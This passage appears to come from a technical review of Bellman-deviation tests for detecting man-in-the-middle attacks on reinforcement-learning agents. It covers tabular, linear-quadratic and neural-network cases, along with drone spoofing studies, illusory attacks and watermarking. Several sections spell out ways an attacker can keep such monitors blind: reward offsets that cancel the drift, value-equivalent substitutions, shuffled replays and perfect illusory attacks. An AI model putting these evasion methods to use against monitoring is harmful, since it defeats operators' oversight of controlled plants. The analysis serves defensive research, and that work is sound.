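Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that Q-learning's convergence time with a learning rate of 1/n depends exponentially on 1/(1 − γ), and gave an example showing that this dependence is unavoidable. Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, derived an error bound for γ above 0.5 that falls only like t^(−R(1 − γ)), where R is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common one. Even with equal frequencies, the bound falls like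 t^(−0.1) at γ = 0.9. To match a drift that falls like t_b^(−0.5), the agent's training time would have to grow with the fifth power of t_b, so the agent would have to train 32 times as long each time the attacker doubled its eavesdropping.

### The random-walk simulation

The experiments in the 2026 paper use the eleven-position walker with three actions and γ = 0.4, a discount factor at which the 1/n rate does little harm. The agent learns by Q-learning, mostly taking the action it rates best and occasionally a random one, while the attacker counts transitions. In the first experiment, the agent trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps and the attacker watched for one episode. The largest mean Bellman deviation stayed below the threshold (1 + γ)ε without an attack and settled above it under attack.

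In the second experiment, Rani and Franceschetti varied how many episodes the agent trained for and how many the attacker eavesdropped on. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination and made a heat map of the share of attacks that the agent detected. The detection rate rose with more training and fell with more eavesdropping. A roughly straight line separates the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the proportional rule predicts.

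This is good evidence for proportional growth in one small environment. It does not test the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, because γ was fixed and the paper does not compare the slope of the line with the predicted value of 9. The paper also does not report the amount of random exploration or the false-alarm rate over the repeated trials. Without the false-alarm rate, the detection rate is hard to interpret, since a threshold that is too low would produce many false alarms as well as many correct detections.

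The attacker's treatment of unseen state-action pairs may also have contributed to the detections. A trained walker spends most of its time near the centre, so an attacker who watches for 1,000 steps may never see some actions at the outer positions. If the attacker has no record of an end position, for example, it will simulate escapes from a position the real walker can never leave, which causes a drift of −1.72. An agent that visits such a pair during the attack could detect this even if its value estimates were very inaccurate. The paper does not separate the effect of these gaps from that of the gradual errors its theory describes.

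### Does every detector need this much training?

The proof that no method can beat proportional growth relies on the information-advantage condition, which is specific to one detector. Under this condition, detection is reliable only if the agent's value error is smaller than the attacker's drift. The drift can be as small as 1/√t_b, and reducing the value error to ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε² samples, so the agent needs at least on the order of t_b samples. However, a test that subtracts a trusted baseline does not need accurate values, and a controller given the plant's dynamics by its designer, like the one studied by Khojasteh and colleagues, needs no training data.

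The conclusion still holds, for a different reason, when the agent knows the environment only through trusted data. The attacker's error at a pair is typically one standard error of an average over n_b visits. If the agent has only a hundredth as many trusted visits, its own standard error is ten times as large. No test on this data can detect an attack with an error of that size at a single pair with a probability more than about 4 percentage points above the test's false-alarm rate. Additional pairs help the agent only by a factor that depends on the environment, so the trusted data must still grow in proportion to t_b.

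The other half of the claim, that the Bellman test succeeds with proportional training, also has a gap. Guaranteeing detection requires a lower bound on the size of the drift, and the 1/√t_b result gives only an upper bound. The attacker's errors are random, and one of them may be close to zero by chance. If only one pair is subject to error, the drift is below 13 percent of its standard deviation one time in ten, and below 1.3 percent one time in a hundred. Raising the detection probability from 90 to 99 percent would therefore take 100 times as much training. Rani and Franceschetti state the result for δ tending to zero, and in that limit no fixed ratio of training times is enough.

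Their use of the smallest drift makes this worse. The walker has 27 pairs with random outcomes. If all have the same standard deviation and number of visits, the smallest of the 27 drifts is typically about 3 percent of one standard deviation, while the largest is about 2.2 standard deviations. An agent would need roughly 5,000 times as much training to get its error below the smallest drift as to detect the largest.

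The algorithm reacts to the largest mean, so the test performs much better than its proof guarantees. With 27 independent errors, all of them are very unlikely to be small, and raising the detection probability from 90 to 99 percent requires only about 1.5 times as much training. For a fixed environment and detection probability, proportional growth is therefore a sound rule, provided that the agent keeps visiting the relevant pairs and its error falls like 1/√t_a.

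### The race with a trusted baseline

The factors in the table are large because an error in one value feeds into the values of earlier states, and the threshold must allow for the worst combination of such errors. Neither effect matters when the agent has a trusted baseline for each pair, because it then compares the average of r + γV̂(x′) during monitoring with the average over n_0 trusted visits. If the rewards are noiseless, the baseline has a standard error of s/√n_0 and the attacker's typical drift is s/√n_b. Both use the same s, now calculated from V̂, so the discount factor cancels in their ratio.

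For the 27 random pairs of the walker, a margin of 3.9 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 0.27 percent. With this margin, after long monitoring, the agent has a 50 percent chance of detecting the attack if its baseline contains twice as many visits per pair as the attacker's recording. The chance rises to 90 percent with four times as many visits and 99 percent with seven times as many. These figures assume normally distributed averages and equal visits, but they would be the same at γ = 0.99. A factor in the millions thus results from the published threshold, and a model-free agent can avoid it.

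Reward noise makes the baseline less precise without affecting the attacker's counts. If the rewards at G have a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent needs about eight times as many baseline visits. When the reward depends only on the current state, the agent can avoid this noise by comparing only the averages of V̂(x′), but it would then miss any tampering with the reward signal.

The agent could not keep pace just by extending its baseline for as long as the feedback stays genuine. Every step that the attacker watches gives the agent a genuine transition, but the attacker builds its simulation from those same transitions. If the baseline covered exactly the stretch that the attacker recorded, the simulation would reproduce the baseline's averages, and the difference would tend to zero however wrong the attacker's probabilities were.

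If the agent combines n_0 trusted visits from before the attacker arrived with the n_b visits that both sides saw, the typical shift under attack is √(n_0/n_b) standard errors of the combined baseline. With 1,000 earlier visits and 10,000 shared ones, the shift is 0.32 standard errors, far below any reasonable margin. The agent's advantage comes from data that the attacker has not seen, such as a baseline recorded on a test bench before anyone connected the machine to a network.

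## Continuous states and neural networks

Computing a separate mean deviation for each state-action pair requires repeated visits to that pair, but a continuous quantity such as temperature, position or speed almost never takes exactly the same value twice. Each mean would then be based on a single deviation, and the pruning step in Rani and Franceschetti's algorithm would discard them all.

The agent can divide the state space into cells and average the deviations within each cell if there are only one or two dimensions. But a simulated drone discussed below observes 12 numbers and chooses 3 more, so with ten intervals for each number, its table would have 10^15 cells. The agent therefore has to pool deviations from different states, and these can cancel each other out. For one class of continuous systems, it is possible to calculate exactly how much a pooled average still reveals.

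### The linear-quadratic version

Rani's thesis applies the Bellman deviation to the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. Rani and Franceschetti presented a version of this work at the American Control Conference in 2024. The state x is a list of n numbers, and the action u is a list of m numbers. The next state is x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are fixed matrices and w is random noise. The cost at each step, c = xᵀSx + uᵀRu, is quadratic in the state and action and may include added noise. Stacking x and u into one list y, and writing C for A and B side by side, gives x′ = Cy + w.

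This problem has no discount factor. The total cost of an endless run is infinite, so the agent instead counts how far each cost exceeds λ, the lowest average cost per step that any policy can achieve. Q*(x, u) is the expected sum of these excesses, and the Bellman equation becomes

Q*(x, u) = c(x, u) − λ + (expected value of V*(x′))

Both functions are quadratic: Q* equals yᵀQy and V* equals xᵀVx for fixed matrices Q and V. The best action is a fixed multiple of the state, u = Kx. A model-free agent learns estimates of Q, V and λ without knowing A and B, and computes for each transition

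d = Q̂(x, u) + λ̂ − c − V̂(x′)

Costs replace rewards here, so a positive deviation now means a better outcome than expected. The test statistic is the sum of all deviations divided by the sum of all |y|², the squared sizes of the state-action lists. An error of ε₁ in the matrix Q̂ can shift a single deviation by up to ε₁|y|², and the division keeps large states from inflating this effect. An error of ε₂ in λ̂ shifts the statistic by ε₂ divided by the average of |y|².

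The thesis sets the threshold at

φ − (ε₁ + ε₂ / average |y|²)

and requires φ to be more than twice the bracket. Here φ is a lower estimate of the smallest singular value of M = CᵀVC − ĈᵀVĈ, where Ĉ is the attacker's estimate of C. This repeats the main difficulty of the 2023 threshold for finite MDPs, because the agent has never seen Ĉ. The bracket is also too small in general. The errors in Q̂ and V̂ enter as separate terms, each up to ε₁, and the proof bounds the two together by a single ε₁, where the triangle inequality gives 2ε₁.

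### A lower bound that fails

If the agent's values are exact, the mean deviation at y under attack is yᵀMy. The proof that the test detects attacks assumes this is at least φ|y|². That would hold if yᵀMy were positive for every nonzero y, but singular values don't determine the sign of yᵀMy. For example, the matrix with 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has both singular values equal to 1, but y = (1, 1) gives yᵀMy = 1 − 1 = 0.

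The problem affects every plant of this kind. C turns n + m numbers into n, so some nonzero combination of state and action leads to a next state of zero, apart from noise. For that combination, the term with C vanishes and yᵀMy is zero or negative. Ĉ, the attacker's matrix, also has such a combination, for which yᵀMy is zero or positive. So either M has a singular value of zero and the bound is uninformative, or yᵀMy takes both signs and the bound is false for some y. If the plant has more inputs than states, M always has a singular value of zero.

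A plant with one state and one input shows how the guarantee fails. Let x′ = x + u + w with a noise variance of 1, and let the cost be x² + 2u². The solution is V = 2, K = −0.5 and λ = 2, so the agent always applies u = −0.5x, and the next state is half the current one plus noise. Suppose the attacker's simulation halves the state regardless of the agent's commands. Then Ĉ = (0.5, 0), and M has the rows (1.5, 2) and (2, 2), with a smallest singular value of 0.266. According to the thesis, the statistic for an agent with exact values must settle at least 0.266 from zero, but it settles at zero because yᵀMy = 0 whenever u = −0.5x.

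No other test could do better here, because the fake states have exactly the same statistics as the real ones while the agent follows its policy. The agent can expose this attacker by adding random perturbations to its commands. With a perturbation variance of 0.1, the statistic settles at 0.11 under attack and stays at zero on the genuine plant, where the Bellman equation holds for every action. These perturbations raise the average cost from 2 to 2.4.

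The printed algorithm also compares the signed statistic with the threshold, as the 2023 algorithm for finite MDPs did. Suppose the attacker estimates A as 1.2 instead of 1 and estimates B correctly. The simulated plant then keeps 0.7 of its state at each step under the agent's policy. The smallest singular value is 0.155 and the statistic settles at −0.384. An agent with exact values would declare no breach because the statistic is negative, even though its magnitude is more than twice the threshold. Comparing the absolute value with the threshold would fix this.

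### A repair for fixed policies

If the agent follows a fixed policy u = Kx, only some combinations of state and action ever occur, and the bound needs to hold only for those. Write F = A + BK for the plant and the policy together, and F̂ for the attacker's version. Then yᵀMy equals xᵀNx with

N = FᵀVF − F̂ᵀVF̂

F is square, so N need not have both positive and negative eigenvalues. If all its eigenvalues have the same sign, the statistic settles at least σ/(1 + k²) from zero, where σ is the smallest singular value of N and k is the largest factor by which K can stretch a state. In the plant with one state, N is a single number, which is zero only if the attacker matches the absolute value of F exactly. The sign of F doesn't matter because V gives x and −x the same value.

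With several states, N can still have both positive and negative eigenvalues. Suppose the system consists of two independent copies of the example plant, and the attacker's simulation keeps 0.632 of the state at each step in the first copy and none in the second. N then has −0.3 and 0.5 on its diagonal. The fake states have an average square of 1.67 in the first copy and 1 in the second, so their contributions of −0.5 and 0.5 cancel and the statistic settles at zero. The repaired bound therefore needs the condition on the eigenvalues and covers only attackers whose errors all push the values in one direction.

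### What the pooled average measures

There is a simpler way to see why these attacks escape. An agent that always takes the action it rates best has Q̂(x, u) = V̂(x), so each of its deviations equals V̂(x) − V̂(x′) + λ̂ − c. Along a trajectory, the next state of one step is the starting state of the following one. When the agent adds up the deviations, every V̂ cancels except the first and the last, and their difference becomes negligible in a long run, provided that the fake states stay bounded on average. The statistic therefore tends to

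(λ̂ − average cost) / average |y|²

The learned value function has dropped out. For such an agent, the pooled test only compares the average cost with the average cost that it expects. It could do this without a Q-function, and the allowance of ε₁ in the threshold serves no purpose. The example plant gives the following results, with exact values and u = −0.5x throughout:

| Feedback | Average cost | Statistic |
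|---|---|---|
| Genuine: keeps 0.5 of the state | 2.00 | 0 |
| Simulation that ignores commands | 2.00 | 0 |
| Simulation that keeps 0.7 | 2.94 | −0.384 |
| Simulation that keeps 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.256 |
| Simulation that keeps 0.7, noise variance 0.68 | 2.00 | 0 |

The last attacker makes two errors that offset each other, so the deviation averages zero over all visited states. At x = 0 the mean deviation is 0.64 because the fake noise is too small, and at x = 2 it is −1.28 because the fake state shrinks too slowly. Rani's thesis excludes this case by assuming that the attacker knows the noise covariance, but a real attacker would have to estimate it along with everything else.

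A less drastic form of pooling would reveal this. In the linear-quadratic case, the mean deviation is always a quadratic function of y plus a constant, with or without an attack. The agent can fit such a function to its deviations by least squares and monitor the coefficients. For the last attacker, a fit against x² gives a constant of 0.64 and a slope of −0.48, while the genuine plant gives zero for both. If the agent's values are wrong, the coefficients on genuine feedback are not zero, but they stay the same whichever states the plant visits, provided the data are varied enough to determine them. The agent can therefore record them in a trusted period and subtract them. This test serves the same purpose as separate means for each pair in a finite MDP. The thesis doesn't propose it, although it needs only quantities that the published algorithm already computes.

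### When the values come from a neural network

Most agents with continuous states estimate Q with a neural network that takes the state (and often the action) as input. The agent can still compute the Bellman deviation of every transition. In 2026, Rani and Franceschetti listed the extension to such networks as future work, so no published guarantee covers this case. They also left applying their full framework to linear plants for future work.

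Pooling has the same weakness as before. With a discount factor, the deviations of an agent that always takes its preferred action average out, in a long run, to

(1 − γ) · (average V̂ over the visited states) − (average reward)

This is why checking the overall average did not reveal the attacker who simulated the two-state machine at half speed. The attack changed neither the share of time spent in each state nor the average reward.

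A network of fixed size may be unable to represent Q* exactly, in which case further training can't reduce the value error ε below some positive limit. The assumption that ε shrinks to zero then fails, though a table can satisfy it because each entry can take any value.

As an extreme case, suppose the agent in the two-state machine example can only assign a single value to both states, perhaps because its sensors don't distinguish them. Ordinary temporal-difference learning then settles at 1.67, where the deviations average zero over a normal run. But the mean deviation stays at −0.17 in the good state G and 0.83 in the bad state B, however long the agent trains. The largest value error is 1.04, so the published threshold is 1.56, more than twelve times the drift of 0.125 that the attack on G causes.

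Subtracting a trusted baseline helps less here than it does with a table. The mean deviation at a single state-action pair doesn't depend on how often the agent visits the pair, but the mean over a group of states depends on the mix of states in the group. If the operator now restarts the machine in B so often that half of the steps begin there, the pooled mean rises from 0 to 0.33, although all the feedback is genuine. A new task, a different starting position or a change in traffic could cause a false alarm in the same way. This couldn't happen with exact values, because the mean would be zero at every state.

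A reasonable compromise is to sort the states into a moderate number of groups, such as by region or predicted value, and keep a trusted baseline for each. With more groups, deviations cancel less and the detector is less sensitive to the mix of states, but each group gets fewer visits, so its average is noisier. One could set the threshold by resampling trusted episodes, as Greenberg and Mannor do. Nobody appears to have tested such a detector against a man-in-the-middle attack.

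### Bellman errors that data cannot reveal

The Bellman error of a trained network measures how far its expectations are from being consistent. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, compare two processes to show that in general no amount of data can determine the size of this error.

In one process, state A always leads to state B with a reward of 0. From B, the process either stays in B with a reward of −1 or returns to A with a reward of 1, each with probability one half. The other process has two versions of B that look identical to the agent. A leads to either version with equal probability. One version always gives a reward of 1 and returns to A. The other always gives a reward of −1 and leads to either version with equal probability. In both processes, an observer sees A, then a run of Bs, then A again. Each B in the run gives a reward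 of −1 except the last, which gives 1. A run of any given length has the same probability in both processes.

If the agent assigns a value of zero everywhere, it is exactly right in the process with a single B, and the Bellman error is zero. In the other process, the expected reward is 1 at one hidden version of B and −1 at the other, so the squared Bellman error averages 2/3 over all steps. The two processes produce the same data, but their Bellman errors differ, as do the values that would minimize those errors.

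This obstacle is separate from the double-sampling problem, because the agent can't tell when it has returned to a state. It also makes the Bellman error on clean data even less useful for setting a threshold than in the tabular case.

This does only limited harm to detection. In both processes, the signed mean deviation across the states that look like B is zero, and the agent can estimate it from ordinary experience. It can also estimate any average of the deviation weighted by features it can observe, including the group means and the least-squares coefficients above. The agent can compare these averages with a trusted baseline without knowing its Bellman error. If an attacker switched from one process to the other, no detector could notice, because the feedback would be statistically identical.

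### A drone with false satellite positions

The closest experiment with a neural network is in Panda (2026), *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*. A simulated drone had to reach a goal among moving aircraft. A learned policy chose its velocity, and a second network, the critic, estimated Q. The drone calculated its position by combining accelerometer readings with satellite navigation, and the attacker added small errors to the satellite positions.

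The built-in defence compares each satellite reading with the position predicted from the accelerometers and rejects readings that differ too much. Panda searched automatically for attacks that would reduce the drone's reward as much as possible while rarely triggering this check. Two of the attacks it found lowered the mission success rate from about 98 percent to between 28 and 29 percent, and raised the median collision rate from about 2 percent to between 70 and 72 percent. Three conventional attacks did less harm, leaving mission success rates of roughly 45, 59 and 67 percent.

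Standard detectors rarely caught the optimized attacks. Panda applied four such detectors, including a cumulative-sum test and a chi-squared test, to the gaps between predicted and measured positions. They scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked sample as more suspicious than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They scored close to 1 on the two conventional attacks with oscillating errors. Detectors that monitored the drone's estimated movements did slightly better against the optimized attacks. Two recurrent neural networks raised an alarm in about 10 to 15 percent of attacked episodes, and a one-class support vector machine did so in about 20 percent.

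Panda then computed the critic's temporal-difference errors with all networks frozen. The distributions of single-step errors with and without an attack overlapped considerably. Averaged over whole episodes, the errors clustered sharply around zero in normal flight and shifted to negative values under both attacks. The Bellman deviation has the opposite sign, so its means under attack were positive, which means the drone did worse than its critic predicted.

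Averaging reveals the shift because it cancels part of the noise but not the shift. A windowed average or a cumulative sum would use the same effect before the episode ends.

The result is weaker evidence for a detector than it may seem. Panda warns that the reward includes the drone's true distance from the nearest obstacle, which the drone may not be able to measure in flight, and concludes that the experiment does not establish "a deployable detection mechanism". Panda also compares only the distributions of the temporal-difference errors, without reporting a detection rate or false-alarm rate. Most of the value terms cancel when an episode's errors are added up, so the episode mean largely reflects how much reward the drone collected compared with what the critic predicted. Because the reward penalizes collisions and about 70 percent of attacked flights ended in one, some of the shift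 may reflect crashes. Comparing only the steps before any collision would show whether the errors give advance warning.

Panda's attack also differs from Rani and Franceschetti's man-in-the-middle attack. Panda's attacker falsifies one sensor, and the drone's rewards still depend partly on what really happens to it. In the man-in-the-middle attack, the agent receives only rewards that match the fake states, so a real crash would not affect the deviations.

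### Earlier uses of values to notice an attack

The idea of watching values for signs of an attacker predates the Bellman deviation test. In *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018) trained an agent while an attacker intermittently corrupted its state observations. A supervising "master" agent switched between two sub-policies, one for normal operation and one for periods of attack. The master used the advantage to judge whether an attack was under way. The advantage is how much better an action turns out than the agent expects on average in that state. Measured over a single step, it is the temporal-difference error.

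Havens and colleagues wanted the agent to keep learning a good policy under attack, and they report less bias in the learned policy than with existing methods. They give no conditions under which the master is certain to notice an attack. The survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) argues that even an attacker who fed the agent a series of likely states would affect the advantage. This holds if the rewards reflect what really happened. If the attacker simulated the plant accurately and the agent computed its rewards from the simulated states, the advantage would be unchanged on average.

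More recently, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) used temporal-difference errors to make a drone policy more robust. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, they trained the policy on increasingly strong disturbances of its observations and kept the distribution of its temporal-difference errors similar from one stage to the next. Against a fixed form of satellite spoofing that had not occurred in training, the policy completed 99 to 100 percent of its missions, compared with 20 to 24 percent for the best competing robust method.

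Panda and colleagues also prove that if an attack keeps the distribution of errors close to that of the last training stage, the loss in performance is bounded. This would limit the harm from attacks too subtle for a monitor to detect in the errors, but the bound doesn't apply to a man in the middle, who can keep every error in the agent's feedback small while steering the real plant anywhere.

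## Tampering that satisfies the check

Suppose that the agent learned Q̂ on clean data, keeps it fixed and has unlimited time to average out the noise. For each state-action pair, the feedback then affects the test only through one number, the average of r + γV̂(x′). The attack leaves the mean Bellman deviation where it was whenever

p̂(r̂ + γv̂) = p(r + γv̂)

where r̂ lists the rewards that the attacker reports. This is a single equation for each pair. When the walker tries to stay at the centre, the attacker has eleven probabilities to choose. They must sum to one and satisfy the equation, so nine of the ten remaining degrees of freedom go unchecked.

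*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) studies such families of models for use in planning. It calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and value functions. An agent that plans with a learned model can save effort by learning any member of the family, because the differences don't affect its plans. An attacker can use the same freedom to simulate a false environment that the Bellman test accepts.

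### Next states of equal value

The bad state of the two-state machine could really be two states, jammed (J) and overheated (H). From the good state G, the machine stays in G with probability 0.9, jams with probability 0.08 and overheats with probability 0.02. The machine earns nothing in J or H, and from either state it returns to G with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where it is. The values are the same as before, 1.875 for G and 0.625 for both J and H.

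Now the attacker reports every overheating as a jam, so that J follows G with probability 0.1 and H never does. The deviation is 0.5625 after a drop to either state, so the mean at G stays at zero and every other property of the deviations is unchanged. No test that uses only the deviations can detect this change. An agent that counted next states would detect the tampering, since a genuine machine has only a 1 percent chance of going about 230 visits to G without overheating.

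Tampering can pass the check even if the two states differ in value. If an overheated machine recovered with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5, its value would fall to about 0.37. Hiding the overheating would then cause a drift of 0.0025, a twelfth of the 0.03 threshold used earlier.

This blind spot comes from the reward function. Overheating may shorten the machine's life, but the values can't reflect that if the designer left it out of the reward. Symmetry can also hide tampering. The walker's positions 1 and −1 are equally good, so an attacker can report every slip from the centre as a slip to the right and go undetected.

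Errors among states of unequal value can also cancel. The attacker could report that, from the centre, the walker never slips two positions but slips one position 53 percent of the time instead of 30. The next position would still be worth 7.45 on average, but the standard deviation of the Bellman deviations would fall from 0.29 to 0.20, so a variance test would help.

### Rewards that cancel the drift

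An attacker who also controls the reward signal can satisfy the check more directly. When the attacker's simulation has G persist with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the mean deviation at G rises by 0.125. Reporting a reward of 1.125 at G instead of 1 lowers every deviation there by 0.125, which returns the mean to zero.

To calculate this offset, the attacker has to know the drift, which depends on the true probabilities and the agent's values. An attacker with mistaken beliefs about the machine can't do this, because it doesn't know the size of its error. The method suits an attacker who knows the true probabilities and deliberately falsifies the feedback, for instance to make the plant look healthier than it is.

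There is also a version that requires no transition model. Suppose the attacker has its own table Q̃, with maxima Ṽ, which it may have stolen from the agent or learned by eavesdropping on states, actions and rewards. It can then report any next state x′ it likes, together with the reward Q̃(i, j) − γṼ(x′). The deviation becomes

Q̂(i, j) − Q̃(i, j) + γ[Ṽ(x′) − V̂(x′)]

which is at most (1 + γ) times the largest difference between the two tables. If they agree to within ε̄, no deviation can exceed the published threshold of (1 + γ)ε̄, however wildly the reported states differ from the truth.

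Several simple checks make such tampering harder. At G, the attacker with a perfect table would report rewards of 0.94 before a stay and 1.56 before a drop, where the agent has only ever received 1. Random reward noise could hide the difference for a while, but the agent can look for it by keeping separate averages of the reward and V̂(x′) instead of only their sum. This requires storing one more number per pair, but no model. With reward noise of standard deviation 0.5, an offset of 0.125 reaches three standard errors after 144 visits.

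A variance test is slower and easier to evade. In the constant-offset attack, the next state contributes a variance of 0.082 to the deviations at G, compared with 0.035 on the real machine. With the same reward noise, this difference takes about 700 visits to reach three standard errors. The attacker can remove the difference by letting G persist with probability 0.1 and reporting a reward of 1.5. The deviations then have the same mean and variance as on the real machine, although the simulated machine fails nine times out of ten. Only the shape of their distribution reveals the attack, because it is the mirror image of the genuine one.

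An independent reward channel would give more protection. If a meter outside the attacker's reach measures the machine's output, the attacker can't choose the offset, and the rewards depend on what the real machine is doing. A machine held in B while the reports place it in G would earn 0, and the deviations at G would rise by 1. The attacker could then move the real plant undetected only to states that earn as much on average as the reported ones. The channel requires an extra meter and a protected line, and the test remains model-free.

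### Replays and exact simulations

A replay consists of genuine transitions. An agent with a fixed deterministic policy responds to each replayed state with the action it took during the recording, so the recorded next state still fits the agent's action. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out that replayed states can appear statistically plausible because the plant itself generated them.

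The recording has to be long enough because, when the attacker plays it in a loop, the mean at each pair settles at the average over the recorded visits, which differs from the true mean by chance. For a recording with 100 visits to G, the mean stays within the threshold of 0.03 if the machine dropped out of G between 6 and 14 times, which happens in 87 percent of such recordings. The attacker can avoid a visible jump at the end of the loop by cutting the recording where it returns to its first state.

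An agent with enough memory can search its history for exact repetitions without values or a model. The attacker can counter this by cutting the recording at every return to the same state and shuffling the pieces. In the limit, this is the same as simulating the plant from counted transition frequencies.

With more data, those frequencies approach the true ones, and the attack becomes a statistical duplicate. If the attacker also sees the agent's actions, no test of the feedback can detect the attack. Rani calls such an attacker "omniscient and undetectable". The model only has to be exact for the state-action pairs the agent visits.

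### How undetectable attacks work against any detector

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turned this limit into a general definition. Their attacker falsifies what the agent observes but does not alter its actions. They compare the probability distributions over whole trajectories of observations and actions with and without the attack, and measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over genuine trajectories, of the logarithm of the ratio between a trajectory's probability without the attack and its probability under attack.

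An ε-illusory attack minimizes the agent's reward while keeping this divergence at or below ε. Here ε limits detectability and is unrelated to the value error. A perfect illusory attack changes some observations but keeps the divergence at zero. The two distributions are then identical, so any test flags attacked trajectories exactly as often as genuine ones.

For positive ε, the divergence limits how well a single trajectory can reveal the attack. With ε = 0.1, a detector that allows false alarms in 5 percent of episodes can catch at most about 21 percent of attacked episodes. But the divergence adds up over independent episodes, so an agent that observes enough of them can detect any attack with positive divergence. The Bellman test lacks this guarantee. Hiding the overheating has a positive divergence but causes no drift, so the test can't detect it however many episodes it uses.

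A one-step example shows how an attacker can lie without changing how often the agent observes each state. The environment starts in one state with probability 1/3 and in another with probability 2/3, and the agent chooses an action based on the state it observes. If the attacker always reports the wrong state, the observed frequencies are reversed and the agent can detect the attack. In the perfect attack, the attacker lies every time in the rarer state and half the time in the more common one. The agent then observes the wrong state two thirds of the time, but the observed frequencies stay the same. Its expected reward, which depends on both state and action, falls from 1 to 1/6.

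In larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used symmetry to build perfect attacks. Their attacker reports the mirror image of the true starting state, which is equally likely, and then simulates the environment exactly. The agent controls the simulation, while its commands push the real system in the wrong direction. This is the same as the exact-model attack, except that a man in the middle could also replace the commands.

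On four standard simulated control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues compared illusory attacks with SA-MDP, a conventional attack that learns the most harmful observations within a size limit. The detector learned a probabilistic model of the dynamics and combined its anomaly scores in a cumulative sum. They tuned the detector to raise false alarms in 3 percent of episodes. The table gives the detection rate for each attack, with the agent's total reward in brackets. The SA-MDP and ε-illusory attacks used the larger of two size limits.

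| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% (−189) | 100% (−1,387) | 3.6% (−980) | 3.0% (−1,205) |
| CartPole | 3.2% (500) | 100% (9) | 3.7% (11) | 3.1% (30) |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% (2,595) | 100% (−1,644) | 0% (−241) | 2.9% (6) |
| Hopper | 2.8% (958) | 95.6% (−762) | 1.6% (−261) | 3.1% (679) |

Avoiding detection weakened the attacks to very different degrees. The perfect attack ruined the agent's performance on CartPole but reduced the reward on Hopper by only 29 percent. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged episodes with the ε-illusory attack less often than genuine ones. The attacker had learned to keep each observation close to the one the dynamics predict, so a detector that also flags unusually low anomaly scores might catch it.

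Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short videos of Pendulum and CartPole to ten graduate students, who had first watched a normal example. The students thought the system differed from the example in 34 percent of unattacked videos, 32 percent of those with an ε-illusory attack and 81 percent of those with an SA-MDP attack. The difference between the unattacked and ε-illusory videos was not statistically significant, but with ten participants and so many false alarms, the study could only have revealed a large difference.

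*CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that act on camera images, includes an illusory attack among its baselines. That version only penalizes each image's distance from a predicted clean image, so it doesn't guarantee a small divergence over the whole trajectory.

### Invisible data in control engineering

Tests that use a full model of the plant also accept some false data. For the plant X′ = aX + U + W, the residual is the reported next state minus the controller's prediction. Suppose the attacker adds e to the command. The real state then departs from its normal course by z, where z′ = az + e. An attacker who knows a can calculate z and subtract it from every reading. The reports then show exactly what would have happened without the attack, so the residual is the ordinary noise W, however large z becomes.

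*Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2016) derives how an attacker can best use this freedom to move a plant to a chosen state. The plant has a chi-squared detector, which raises an alarm when the squared residual, scaled by its variance without an attack, exceeds a threshold. If the attack adds no bias to the residual, the alarm rate equals the false-alarm rate, and small biases change it only slightly. With one sensor and a threshold at three standard deviations, a bias of half a standard deviation raises the probability of an alarm at each reading from 0.27 percent to at most 1.2 percent.

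The zero-bias attacker needs to know the plant and must control suitable sensors and actuators. An attacker can get past the Bellman test with less knowledge and control. Hiding the overheating or removing the double slips satisfies that test, but a model-based residual responds to either change if it tests the whole distribution of next states.

### Secret variation in the agent's actions

The defender can add a watermark to its commands to counter replays and simulations. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) shows that when an honest actuator does this, a dishonest sensor that doesn't know the watermark can pass two variance tests only if the distortion it adds has zero average power.

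A Q-learner can use its own random exploration in a similar way. Suppose the walker normally tries to stay at the centre but secretly tries "left" and "right" 5 percent of the time each. The values of "stay" and "left" there are 7.98 and 7.72. In a replay, the next position resulted from the recorded action, which was usually "stay", so "left" appears to turn out better than it should. The mean deviation for "left" settles at about −0.23, which is three standard errors from zero after about 16 tries of "left", or about 320 visits to the centre.

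The same idea works against an attacker that has a perfect model but can observe neither the action nor its effect on the real plant. The reported next state then can't depend on the action. If the reward doesn't depend directly on the action either, the average of r + γV̂(x′) has the same value m for every action in a given state. The mean deviations for two actions are Q̂(i, 1) − m and Q̂(i, 2) − m, so at least one has a magnitude of at least half the gap between the two Q̂ values. For "stay" and "left", half the gap is 0.13. Detection is certain in the long run if the gap exceeds 2(1 + γ)ε̄.

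This test uses only the Q-table, but it unavoidably lowers the walker's expected reward. Each time the walker tries "left" at the centre, it loses 0.26 in expected discounted reward, the same gap that reveals the attack. Secretly alternating between "left" and "right" would reveal nothing, since their values are equal.

*A Dynamic Watermarking Algorithm for Finite Markov Decision Problems* (2021) developed a watermark for finite MDPs and found that the loss in control performance grows linearly with the watermark's strength. Tang, Song and Gupta (2025) published the method as a journal article, *Dynamic Watermarking for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The method's detector is more sensitive than the Bellman test to changes among states of equal value, but it needs the true transition probabilities. The 2021 paper also confirms that a simulated plant can pass without triggering an alarm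 under a deterministic policy.

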